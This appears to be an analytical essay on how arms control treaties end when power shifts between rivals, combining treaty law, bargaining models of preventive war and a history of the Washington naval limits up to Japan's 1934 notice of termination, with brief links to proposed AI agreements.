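# Why Arms Control Treaties Collapse When Power Shifts, and What This Implies for AI Agreements

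## How arms control treaties end and how power shifts

In an arms control treaty, states that remain possible enemies agree to limit their weapons, or what they conceal from each other about them. They set these limits at one moment, but their strength keeps changing afterward. Economies grow or stall, engineers develop new weapons, and governments that never signed build their own forces.

Most of the historical evidence considered here comes from six cases: the Washington limits on battleships, the disarmament of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and New START. New START was the last to end, expiring in February 2026. How far changes in relative strength explain these endings is disputed. The question matters for proposals to limit artificial intelligence (AI) by treaty,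 because one state might pull far ahead of the rest while the treaty was in force.

### What counts as arms control

The usual definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They observe that a state's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Michael Krepon, *Defining Arms Control*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009). Both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, in making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and in limiting any war that comes. Arms control is cooperation between rivals for those ends.

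The definition requires each state to depend for its security partly on the restraint of a prospective adversary, which Larsen (2002), in *An Introduction to Arms Control*, calls a high-stakes gamble. It does not require anyone to own fewer weapons. Larsen points out that states may even agree to increase some categories of arms if that makes a crisis less likely to turn into war. Donald Brennan, another writer of the founding period whom Krepon quotes, wanted the measures to remove more danger than they introduced. Whether a treaty does so depends on how the dangers with it compare to the dangers without it, and that can change while the text of the treaty stays the same.

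Disarmament differs from arms control, though governments often blur the two. In *Withdrawal Clauses In Disarmament Treaties*, Sims (1999) describes arms control agreements as security bargains meant to stabilise a relationship, whereas disarmament means at least a reduction and, classically, giving up a type of weapon. Disarming a defeated state is even further from arms control, because the victors accept no comparable limits. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* places the disarmament of Iraq in the 1990s outside the term's conventional meaning because it was not reciprocal.

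By that standard Versailles was not really arms control. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists it with Rome's disarmament of Carthage as a case of victors seeking advantage. But he also says the two stronger powers imposed the Washington ratio of ten to six between the American or British navy and the Japanese one. The line between a bargain and a dictated limit is therefore less clear than the definitions suggest, and Versailles is still useful as the extreme case.

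### Five ways a treaty stops working

The simplest way for a treaty to end is to reach the end of the term its parties set. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* gives the example of New START, which had a ten-year term that could be extended by no more than five years. The United States and Russia used the whole extension, and after that they could have kept legal limits only through a new agreement.

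Withdrawal is open exit by one party, usually with notice. Older treaties call it denunciation, and Helfer treats the two terms as synonyms. Withdrawal ends a bilateral treaty, but the remaining parties to a multilateral treaty normally stay bound. The Washington treaty was an exception, because a single notice of termination ended it for all five parties. Japan gave that notice in the last days of 1934, and Time reported that the treaty and its London supplement were to lapse together two years later.

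A state can also suspend a treaty, which means it stops performing its obligations while the treaty continues to exist. During a lawful suspension, the parties must still not obstruct a later resumption. A party terminates a treaty for breach when it cites another party's serious violation as its reason for ending the treaty.

A state can also evade a treaty by secretly breaking its limits while remaining a party. The treaty remains legally in force, and the other parties may keep to their own limits without knowing about the violation. *Arms Control and Arms Race* cites Fred Iklé's point that no treaty can make punishment automatic, so states that catch a cheater still have to decide whether to respond.

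These forms can overlap. Maurer notes that Japan cheated on its interwar naval commitments as well as leaving them. Withdrawals are less rare than their reputation suggests. Helfer reports a count of 1,546 denunciations and withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, although only 191 of those agreements (3.5 per cent) had lost any party this way. The count covers every subject from labour law to whaling, so it is weak evidence of how often states leave treaties with military rivals.

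### The Vienna Convention rules

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which took effect in 1980, sets out the general law on these matters. It does not apply to earlier treaties, and the United States signed it but never ratified it, so it did not formally govern most of the six endings. Many lawyers treat much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the convention. Helfer calls it an open question whether the exit rules are customary law.

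Four articles matter most, in the text that Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1980), publishes.

- **Article 54** permits exit in accordance with the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56** covers treaties with no exit clause. A state may not leave one unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.
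- **Article 60** covers material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a bilateral treaty the injured party may terminate or suspend. In a multilateral one the other parties can terminate only by unanimous agreement, though a party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- **Article 62** covers a fundamental change of circumstances.

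Humphrey Waldock, who drafted an earlier version of Article 56 for the UN's International Law Commission, proposed sorting treaties by subject. Helfer recounts that Waldock listed alliances among the treaties a state could leave and disarmament treaties among those that would continue indefinitely. The drafters could not agree on such a list, so they settled for the vaguer test of the treaty's "nature".

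Article 60 also has a provision well suited to arms control. If one state's breach of a multilateral treaty radically changes every party's position, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself. For example, if one of five parties to a naval treaty secretly doubled its fleet, each of the other four could do so without waiting for a unanimous vote.

Article 62 is poorly suited to complaints about shifting power. The party invoking it must show that nobody foresaw the change, that the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and that the change radically transforms the extent of the obligations still to be performed. It cannot rely on a change that its own breach produced. A rival's growth is usually foreseeable. That growth makes a limit of ten ships more dangerous to keep, but the limit is still ten ships, so the obligation itself has not obviously grown. A government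 might win the argument that it has, but it would be foolish to count on it.

### The supreme-interests clause

Negotiators of nuclear treaties therefore wrote in their own withdrawal clauses. The model is the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It lets a party leave on three months' notice if that party decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests (Hansard, 1963). The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START all contain versions of this clause.

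Sims breaks the withdrawal clause into tests of how extraordinary the events are, how relevant they are to the treaty and how large the threat is. On paper, these tests permit withdrawal in fewer cases than a general appeal to changed circumstances would. But as Sims says, they are weak because the departing state applies them to itself and no other party or court can overrule it. The legal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes the jurist Schwelb's reply that the state must still decide in good faith. That is a legal duty, though it's hard to see who would enforce it against a great power.

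The wording was deliberately vague. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, trace it to Soviet reluctance in 1963 to name states such as China, which might test a bomb from outside the treaty. The phrase "related to the subject matter" let both superpowers allude to such tests without naming a country. When they reused the clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, they also required a withdrawing state to notify the UN Security Council and say which events had made withdrawal necessary.

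Nigeria proposed going further and letting a party leave the NPT if another state's refusal to join endangered "the existing or potential balance of power in its area". This would have made a power shift an explicit ground for exit. Canada objected that such terms would delay ratification, and the final text left them out.

There is little evidence that requiring a government to explain its withdrawal restrains it. In *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström examined the American exit from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the NPT in 2003. He found neither government's explanation persuasive, saw no sign that the duty to explain had moderated either one, and observed no negative consequences for leaving. Heavy UN sanctions on North Korea came in 2006, after it had tested a nuclear device. Two cases can't establish much, and nobody can count the withdrawals that governments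 considered and dropped.

The notice period may matter more than the tests. Sims cites a commentary on the Chemical Weapons Convention in which Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp describe the convention's ninety-day notice period as time to talk the departing state out of its decision or to prepare for the consequences. Helfer explains that a state remains bound by every obligation during the notice period and is still responsible for earlier violations after it leaves. But arms control treaties tend to require less notice than other treaties. Sims found that the early multilateral arms control treaties required three months, while treaties in other fields usually required a year.

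### Four kinds of power shift

A power shift is an actual or expected change in what states could win or build if they stopped cooperating. At least four separate things can change.

Treaties mostly limit deployed forces, meaning the ships, missiles and troops in service now, because these are the easiest to count. The Washington treaty, whose text appears in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), set exact tonnage ceilings for battleships and aircraft carriers.

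Industrial capacity determines how quickly a state could add to those forces. Most arms control treaties don't limit shipyards, steel or skilled workers, so a state can usually expand them without breaking the rules. The Washington treaty froze naval bases and repair facilities on many Pacific islands but did not limit shipyards at home.

Technology changes the military value of the weapons a treaty counts. The Washington negotiators classed existing aircraft carriers as "experimental" and let their owners replace them regardless of age, within the total tonnage limit. *Arms Control and Arms Race* describes how the parties then shifted money and attention from battleships to carriers.

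The fourth is the strength of an outside state, meaning one that the treaty does not bind but whose forces matter to the parties. China was in that position in 1963. If an outside state threatens one party much more than another, its growth also changes the balance between the parties.

Different measures of power can shift in opposite directions. Suppose that Arland has 100 warships and can build 6 a year, while Borland has 60 and can build 4. They sign a treaty that freezes both fleets. Ten years later, Arland's fleet has shrunk to 80, but it has doubled its yards and could build 12 ships a year. Borland's fleet and yards are unchanged. Borland has gained in ships in service, from 60 per cent of Arland's fleet to 75 per cent. But if the treaty ended and both built at full capacity for five years, Arland would have 140 ships and Borland 80, or 57 per cent, slightly below the 62 per cent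 that the same race would have produced at the start. Suppose also that Borland invents a torpedo that makes large ships easy to sink, and that a third state, outside the treaty, stations 30 ships off Borland's coast. The torpedo helps Borland, but the third state's fleet ties down ships that Borland would need against Arland.

Which of the two countries has become stronger depends on the kind of contest. Borland might do well in a war next month but badly in a race to build weapons, so each government could honestly tell its parliament that the treaty now favours the other side. Expected shifts in power matter as well as completed ones, because a promise loses value when everyone foresees that its maker will later gain by breaking it (the commitment problem).

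The table below gives the basic facts of the six cases. Ahlström and Helfer cover the ABM dates. *The breakdown of nuclear arms control and its implications* (Forss) covers the American announcement on INF and Russia's matching decision the next day.

| Treaty or system | Years in force | Limits | Who left or evaded | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval limits | August 1923 to December 1936 | Battleship replacement tonnage: 525,000 each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy; also carrier tonnage and the size and guns of ships | Japan left | Two years, from December 1934 |
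| Versailles disarmament of Germany | From January 1920; Germany openly repudiated the military limits in March 1935 | German army of 100,000 men; no air force, tanks or submarines | Germany evaded, then repudiated | None |
| ABM Treaty | October 1972 to June 2002 | Defences against long-range ballistic missiles | United States left | Six months, from December 2001 |
| INF Treaty | June 1988 to August 2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | United States left, accusing Russia of evasion, which Russia denied | Six months, from February 2019 |
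| Open Skies Treaty | From January 2002; still in force among the remaining parties | No weapons limits; parties must admit unarmed observation flights | United States left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 | Six months in each case |
| New START | February 2011 to February 2026 | 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Neither party withdrew; Russia suspended participation in February 2023 | None for expiry; Russia's suspension followed within days of its announcement |

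## Why promises of restraint weaken when power shifts

A government can sign a treaty intending to keep it and still fail to convince its rivals that it will. They want to know what it will do once it is stronger, and they can infer little about that from its present intentions.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) analyzed this problem in the case of war. Fighting destroys lives and money, so in principle there is always some division of the disputed prize that both sides would prefer to a war over it. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fight. One is that each side hides its strength or resolve and has reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which is hard for states to escape because no court or police force can hold them to a deal.

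Fearon's central case is preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. In a preemptive war, a state attacks to get the advantage of striking first. Fearon imagines a rising state that demands a share of the prize in each period, and a declining state that either accepts or fights. Both know their odds of winning a war now and in later periods.

Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand the most its rival will accept without fighting. It may promise today to ask for less, but nothing will hold it to that promise. The declining state therefore compares fighting now, while its odds are good, with accepting a generous share today and a poor settlement later. The rising state can improve today's offer, but it can't concede more than everything in dispute, and if even that wouldn't make up for the poor settlement later, the declining state attacks.

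### A bargain over two periods

Suppose Arland is declining, Borland is rising, and they dispute a province worth 1 in each of two periods. Whoever wins a war keeps the province from then on. War lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 for each period that remains.

Arland has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now. The winner would get 2, and each side would lose 0.2 by fighting. Arland can therefore expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 from fighting immediately, and Borland can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4.

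Suppose first that Arland's chance of winning will fall to 0.1. A war in the second period would then be worth 0.1 minus 0.1, or nothing, to Arland, so Borland can demand the entire province and Arland will give in. Borland can offer at most the entire province in the first period, so waiting yields Arland at most 1.0. That is less than the 1.2 Arland expects from fighting in the first period, so no bargain holds.

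Arland and Borland would both do better than in a war if Arland received 0.65 in each period, which would give Arland 1.3 in total and Borland 0.7. But Arland has no reason to believe that Borland will hand over 0.65 in the second period, when Arland's threat to fight will be worthless.

Now suppose that Arland's chance falls only to 0.4. A war in the second period would be worth 0.3 to Arland, so Borland must leave it at least that much. Waiting can then yield Arland as much as 1.3, so a bargain exists. Borland has to offer at least 0.9 in the first period. If it offers exactly that, it collects 0.1 now and 0.7 later, twice what it could expect from war. Arland fights only if it expects its chance to fall below 0.3.

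In these figures, as in Fearon's model, the rising state makes every demand, so Borland keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding a war in the second period. If Arland made the demands instead, it could keep that saving. Waiting would then give Arland up to 1.2, the same as fighting, even after a fall to 0.1. So how far power must shift to become dangerous depends on who has the better bargaining position as well as on military strength.

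Arland and Borland agree about the odds, and Borland may have no wish to invade anyone. Fearon stresses that the declining state, Arland, fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears a later attack. He also points out that Arland has its own commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than give in, Borland would gain no leverage from its growth. But Borland knows that giving in will be Arland's better choice when the time comes.

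### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Call the rising state 1 and the declining state 2. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each could secure by fighting in period t, let B be the total value of everything they have to divide from now on, and let δ be the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. Bargaining fails if

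δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth, from one period to the next, in what the rising state can take by force. The right side is the surplus the two states keep by staying at peace. War follows when the shift in power is larger than the surplus.

In Powell's version of the preventive war model, if states care about the future almost as much as the present, war occurs when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in the growing state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a rise of about 11 percentage points is enough to cause war. If it destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points. If it destroys half, no shift is large enough, because a chance of winning can't rise by more than 100 points.

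Speed matters because Powell's condition depends only on how much power shifts within one period. The rising state has to compensate its rival before the new power arrives. It can do so ten times if the shift takes ten periods, but only once if the shift takes one. But *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin, 2017) models shifts over many periods and finds that slow but persistent ones can also cause war, sometimes after a delay. Powell's condition is therefore better read as sufficient for a breakdown than as necessary for one.

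Powell also finds a power shift hidden in first-strike advantages, because a state that keeps talking instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to attack first. Suppose two equal states each have a 0.6 chance of winning if they strike first and a 0.4 chance if they strike second. Letting the rival strike first then lowers a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, even though neither army has grown. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, no peaceful division is safe, but some divisions are safe if war destroys a fifth.

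### From wars to treaties

A state loses much less by leaving an arms control treaty than by starting a war, which suggests that a smaller shift in power could end a treaty. But Powell's argument also requires that a state can lock in a gain by acting. Withdrawal alone locks in very little, because the state still has to build weapons, and its rivals can build them too.

For a party to a treaty, the comparison is roughly this:

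gain from breakout before others respond < value of continued mutual restraint.

A party stays in an agreement as long as it expects to gain less from breaking out than from continued restraint. The gain from breaking out is the yearly advantage it brings, multiplied by the number of years others need to notice and catch up. The gain from restraint is how much better each year of it is than a year of open arms racing, multiplied by the number of years the party expects restraint to last.

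Suppose a treaty limits missiles in two states, Arland and Borland. If either state exceeded the limits, it would gain an advantage worth 10 a year until the other responded, which would take one year. Restraint is worth 3 a year to each state, and each government looks eight years ahead. A state that broke the limits would therefore gain 10 but lose 24 over those eight years, so both stay in the treaty.

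Then Borland doubles its missile factories. It could now gain 20 from a year's head start. It would also do better in the arms race that followed, so restraint is worth only 2 a year to it, or 16 in all. Because 20 is more than 16, Borland leaves the treaty. Arland now has more reason to stay, because it would gain less from breakout and suffer more in an open race.

| Situation | Gain from breakout | Value of restraint | Result |
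|---|---|---|---|
| Either state at signing | 10 × 1 year = 10 | 3 × 8 years = 24 | Stays |
| Borland after doubling its factories | 20 × 1 year = 20 | 2 × 8 years = 16 | Leaves |
| Arland after Borland's expansion | 6 × 1 year = 6 | 4 × 8 years = 32 | Wants to stay |
| Arland, expecting Borland to leave in three years | 10 × 1 year = 10 | 3 × 3 years = 9 | Leaves first |

In the last row, expectation alone makes breakout the better choice, with no change in anyone's forces. Arland sees the foundations of the new factories and concludes that it can count on only three more years of restraint from Borland. Those years are worth 9, while breakout today is still worth 10.

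Expecting a treaty to end seems to make each side more likely to leave early, but the example overstates this effect. Taken literally, its reasoning implies that any treaty with a known end date would collapse. If Arland expected four more years, it would stay for now but plan to leave next year, and Borland could work that out and leave today. Yet New START had a fixed term, and both sides observed its limits for years. Governments are usually unsure when a rival will leave, and the example ignores the political damage of leaving.

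The weaker party can be the one that leaves. A treaty that fixes a country's navy at 60 per cent of its rival's loses value for that country if it thinks it could reach 80 per cent in an arms race, even though it would still be behind.

The response time matters as much as the size of the advantage. If Arland needed three years to catch up instead of one, breakout at the original rate would gain Borland 30, and Borland would leave the treaty even without building new factories. Response time also matters for a pause in AI development. In the extreme case, the victim can never respond. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future cooperation can't protect them, however long they expect to live side by side, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

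### Leaving later and acting now

Rising and declining states abandon restraint for different reasons and at different times. A rising state usually benefits from waiting, because the treaty limits its rival while its own economy or technology improves. It can leave once the limits hurt it more than they help. It has a reason to hurry only if waiting is risky, for example because its rival is too exhausted to respond now but will soon recover.

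A declining state's position worsens as it waits, so it may attack, break out of the treaty while it still has the industry to win a race, or demand new terms while its threats are still effective. To outsiders, these moves can look like unprovoked aggression by a state that was doing well under the existing arrangement. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same logic to states that watch a rival approach superhuman AI.

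Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growing strength of Russia's army, and both they and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to press harder in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint there might have suited everyone, but Fearon thinks it would have been so obviously unenforceable that nobody had reason to propose it. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about 1914, because Germany seems to have hoped that Russia would back down. He concludes that the fear of decline made Berlin more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

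A state can also have a motive for preventive war when power isn't shifting. Powell notes that most bargaining models treat fighting as costly and peacetime arms as free. But if deterring a rival forever costs more than a war to remove the threat, a state may choose war even though deterrence works. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. He worried that the unending cost of deterrence would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". A treaty that makes deterrence cheaper weakens this motive, and the saving is added to the right side of the inequality.

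### Bargaining over future power

In the bargaining described so far, states divide a prize while their power shifts regardless of what they agree. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, objects that this overlooks an obvious solution: if the rising state's future strength is the problem, it can agree now to limit that strength.

He starts from a two-period model much like the one above. If both states value the two periods equally, no peaceful outcome exists when the rising state's chance of winning more than doubles. He then lets each offer include a share of military resources as well as territory. With this change, the states always reach a peaceful deal, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been.

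In the two-period example, Arland's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.1 if there are no limits on weapons, so it attacks at once and leaves Borland with an expected 0.4. If Borland gives up enough weapons that Arland's chance falls only to 0.4, Arland can accept 0.9 of the province now and 0.3 later. Borland then gets 0.8 in total, twice what it would expect from the war.

Arms control treaties are bargains of this kind, and Chadefaux cites the Washington treaty and the INF Treaty as examples. He also describes how Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister, kept the French navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because states often decline to build what they know a rival would not tolerate. This is plausible but hard to test, because those decisions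 often go unrecorded.

The objection means that an account of treaty collapse has to show not only that the balance of power shifted but also why the two states failed to adjust the limits. If they could trade away future power when they signed, they could in principle do so again when conditions changed.

Part of the answer is the model's assumption that once states agree on a division of military resources, that division holds until the next round. This is realistic when a state scraps a battleship, because the ship stays scrapped. But if the state promises not to build a new one, it has to keep that promise every year, so the old commitment problem returns.

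Chadefaux acknowledges that the remedy fails in several situations, including when a capability is hard to give up or divide. A state can't hand over its engineers' knowledge or its army's experience, and a first nuclear weapon changes the balance of power all at once, so no partial measure is available. He considers the problem of knowledge and experience less serious than it looks, since knowledge and morale win wars only in combination with material things that states can limit. That argument works better for tanks than for a technology that can produce a large effect from a small amount of material.

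The problem is harder when the source of a state's future power is also something it values for its own sake. China might agree to limit its missiles, but Chadefaux doubts that it would slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours. The outcome then depends on how patient each state is. A rising state that cares about the future can make large concessions now and recover them as it grows, but one that mostly wants benefits today will refuse, and a patient rival in decline may then fight. Chadefaux guesses that a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pair, but he admits that it is hard to observe how much governments discount the future.

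Other states complicate the bargain further. If Borland disarms to reassure Arland, it also becomes weaker against a third country on its other border. It may lose more there than it gains by avoiding a conflict with Arland, and each additional rival adds to the loss. Chadefaux demonstrates this in a deliberately simple model without alliances, so the result shows that a third country can cause a deal between two states to fail, but not how often this happens.

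Domestic politics can also undermine promises of restraint. A leader who accepts a limit can't bind their successors, and voters or officers may value a large fleet for its prestige. In Powell's account, a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would improve its chances of staying in office. But uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can also make arms control between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

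Finally, states can bargain over a future shift in power only if they can detect it in advance. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, find that when military investment is fully visible, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. When a state can build in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence that it is building anything. More inspection could reduce this uncertainty, but Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, identify the need for monitoring as the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, and what they see may also help its enemies attack it.

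## The Washington naval limits and Japan's withdrawal

Battleships are hard to hide, so the naval powers of the 1920s agreed to limit them without inspecting one another's dockyards. The Washington treaty required each government to report only the dates and dimensions of its replacement battleships and aircraft carriers. The treaty held for more than thirteen years, until Japan ended it.

Japan had the smallest navy and the weakest industry of the three Pacific powers, and the treaty kept the United States from using its factories to pull further ahead. Japan therefore seemed to have the most reason to keep the limits.

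### The bargain of 1922

During the First World War, Congress approved what was then the largest naval expansion in American history, and after the war Japan's parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. According to Roger Dingman's survey for the U.S. Naval Institute, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing to stop this race. Every country would stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), scrap the ships he listed, and keep to a fixed ratio. President Harding had already told Hughes that if the others refused, the United States would race them.

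The ratio was 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, or 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons. These were ceilings for replacement ships, and the fleets the parties first kept differed slightly. The text in *Foreign Relations of the United States* lists 18 American ships of 500,650 tons, 22 British ships of 580,450 tons and 10 Japanese ships of 301,320 tons. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions, no party could start building one for ten years. Japan gave up fourteen ships it was building or planning, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*.

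Japan's naval staff wanted 70 percent of American strength and got 60. The difference mattered because they planned for a single decisive battle near Japan, against an American fleet that had just crossed the Pacific. They reckoned that an attacker needed about 50 percent more ships than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent larger than Japan's under the 70 percent ratio, just short of what an attacker needed, but 67 percent larger under the 60 percent ratio.

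Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, therefore asked in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, which became Article XIX. The freeze covered the American territories of Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. It also covered British Hong Kong but not Singapore, which lies west of the negotiators' line at 110° east. Japan accepted the same freeze on Formosa and several of its smaller island groups. An American fleet would now have to fight at the far end of the Pacific without a strong base for repairs and fuel, so a Japanese fleet with 60 percent of American strength might be as effective as one with 70 percent would have been without the freeze.

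According to JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, Kato agreed to the ratio in principle because of Japan's financial burden and the value of cooperating with Washington, and then proposed the base freeze. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw limiting Japan's fleet as necessary to get a limit on America's. He was also at a disadvantage because, without his knowledge, American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports of the terms Japan would need before it accepted 60 percent.

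His namesake and naval adviser, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, took the result as a humiliation. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, he swore that "war with America starts today!"

Under Article XXI of the treaty, a government could call a conference to reconsider the limits if it thought new circumstances had materially affected its naval security. But any amendment needed every party's agreement, so a dissatisfied party had little leverage except the threat to leave.

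### The 1930 London treaty

The Washington treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and their guns at 8 inches, but did not cap the number of cruisers. The naval powers then competed in building them, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to stop the competition. Dingman recounts that before the talks, an American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth".

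A second conference, in London in 1930, set tonnage limits for smaller warships. The limits below come from NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, and the totals and percentages are calculated from them. Heavy cruisers were cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
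| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* lists the demands Japan's cabinet took into the talks: 70 percent of American tonnage in smaller warships overall, 70 percent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japan got 69.75 percent overall, but had to cut its own force by a third to get equality in submarines. In heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides thought essential in a Pacific battle, it got 60 percent.

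The negotiators softened the cruiser limit by delaying the last three American ships. The United States would have fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 but would complete the sixteenth, seventeenth and eighteenth no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage would therefore be 72 percent of America's in 1935, then 68, 64 and finally 60 percent. The delay made it easier to win support for the compromise in 1930, but it also meant that everyone in the Japanese navy could see in the treaty when their position would get worse.

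Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval general staff, opposed the deal. Prime Minister Hamaguchi answered that refusing it risked an arms race Japan could not win. Hirohito told Hamaguchi to make every effort to conclude a treaty, and Kato gave way. The navy's supporters then argued that the cabinet had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces by overruling the naval chief of staff. Hamaguchi won ratification in October 1930, but a gunman shot him about six weeks later and he eventually died of the wound.

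Asada (1993), in *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, uses Japanese naval records to trace the split to the years just after the Washington conference. Officers on the general staff, who drew up the war plans, opposed the arms limits that the Navy Ministry defended. Kato Tomosaburo had protected the ministry's position, but he died in 1923, and nobody of equal standing took his place. After 1930 his opponents gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of senior posts, and in 1933 and 1934 Navy Minister Osumi forced several leading supporters into retirement.

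The London treaty also contained an "escalator clause", Article 21. The treaty's limits on smaller warships bound only the three Pacific powers, so France, Italy and other countries could still build. If their building materially affected one party's security, that party could raise its own tonnage after stating by how much and why, and the other two could then increase theirs in proportion. The Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* records that the three governments corresponded in 1936 about keeping extra tonnage under this article and another. The clause was a sensible response to the growth of outside states, but it did nothing for a party that objected to the ratio itself.

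### From Manchuria to the notice of termination

In September 1931 Japanese officers seized Manchuria without their government's approval, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations over the dispute. Naval officers took part in the murder of Prime Minister Inukai in May 1932. By late 1934 the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, was reporting rumours of new plots by young officers to assassinate ministers and set up a military dictatorship.

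The balance at sea was also about to change. The United States had left much of its treaty allowance unbuilt, which gave Japan a better ratio in practice than on paper. Roosevelt began to close this gap in 1933 with nearly a quarter of a billion dollars for new warships, and in March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson-Trammell Act, which authorized a fleet up to the treaty limits. Dingman puts the programme at more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. All of these ships were legal under the limits agreed in 1922 and 1930. Japan's ceiling was fixed, and the United States was now going to build up to its own.

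Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build to treaty strength. He thought Tokyo would look for a compromise once new American ships proved that assumption wrong. The army and navy were already taking about 47 percent of the budget, and he could not see how Japan would pay for parity with the United States and Britain. He called his forecast guesswork, and it was wrong, but it shows that an informed observer thought Japan had strong reasons to stay in the treaty.

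At preparatory talks in London in October 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", meaning one total tonnage that no navy could exceed. It also wanted to abolish or drastically cut ships it called offensive. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, replied that he could not see why a smaller navy hurt Japan's prestige, since the United States had a smaller army than Japan and did not feel humiliated by it.

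The British tried to find out what Tokyo actually wanted. According to *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, a telegram summarizing the talks published by the Office of the Historian, Foreign Secretary John Simon thought a face-saving formula might work. The preamble of a new treaty would recognize each country's equal sovereign right to arm, and the parties would then declare building programmes that kept their fleets at existing levels. Press reports that November said Japan had rejected the idea, but Davis had no official confirmation.

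Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty at the earliest permitted date. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted to discontinue the ratio system and had asked the other powers to give notice jointly. None of them would, so Japan had to act alone. He added that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

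The Foreign Office in Tokyo was blunter. In a statement that appears in Papers Past's *Full Security*, a press report from the time, it called the inferior ratio "detrimental to our national prestige" and a lasting source of discontent. It also argued that the development of warships, aircraft and other weapons meant the existing treaties no longer protected Japan.

Secretary of State Cordell Hull answered the same day in the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State, December 29, 1934* (1934). He accepted Japan's right to end the treaty but said that countries with different defensive needs could not all have equal armaments. He pointed out that two years remained to negotiate.

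### The walkout

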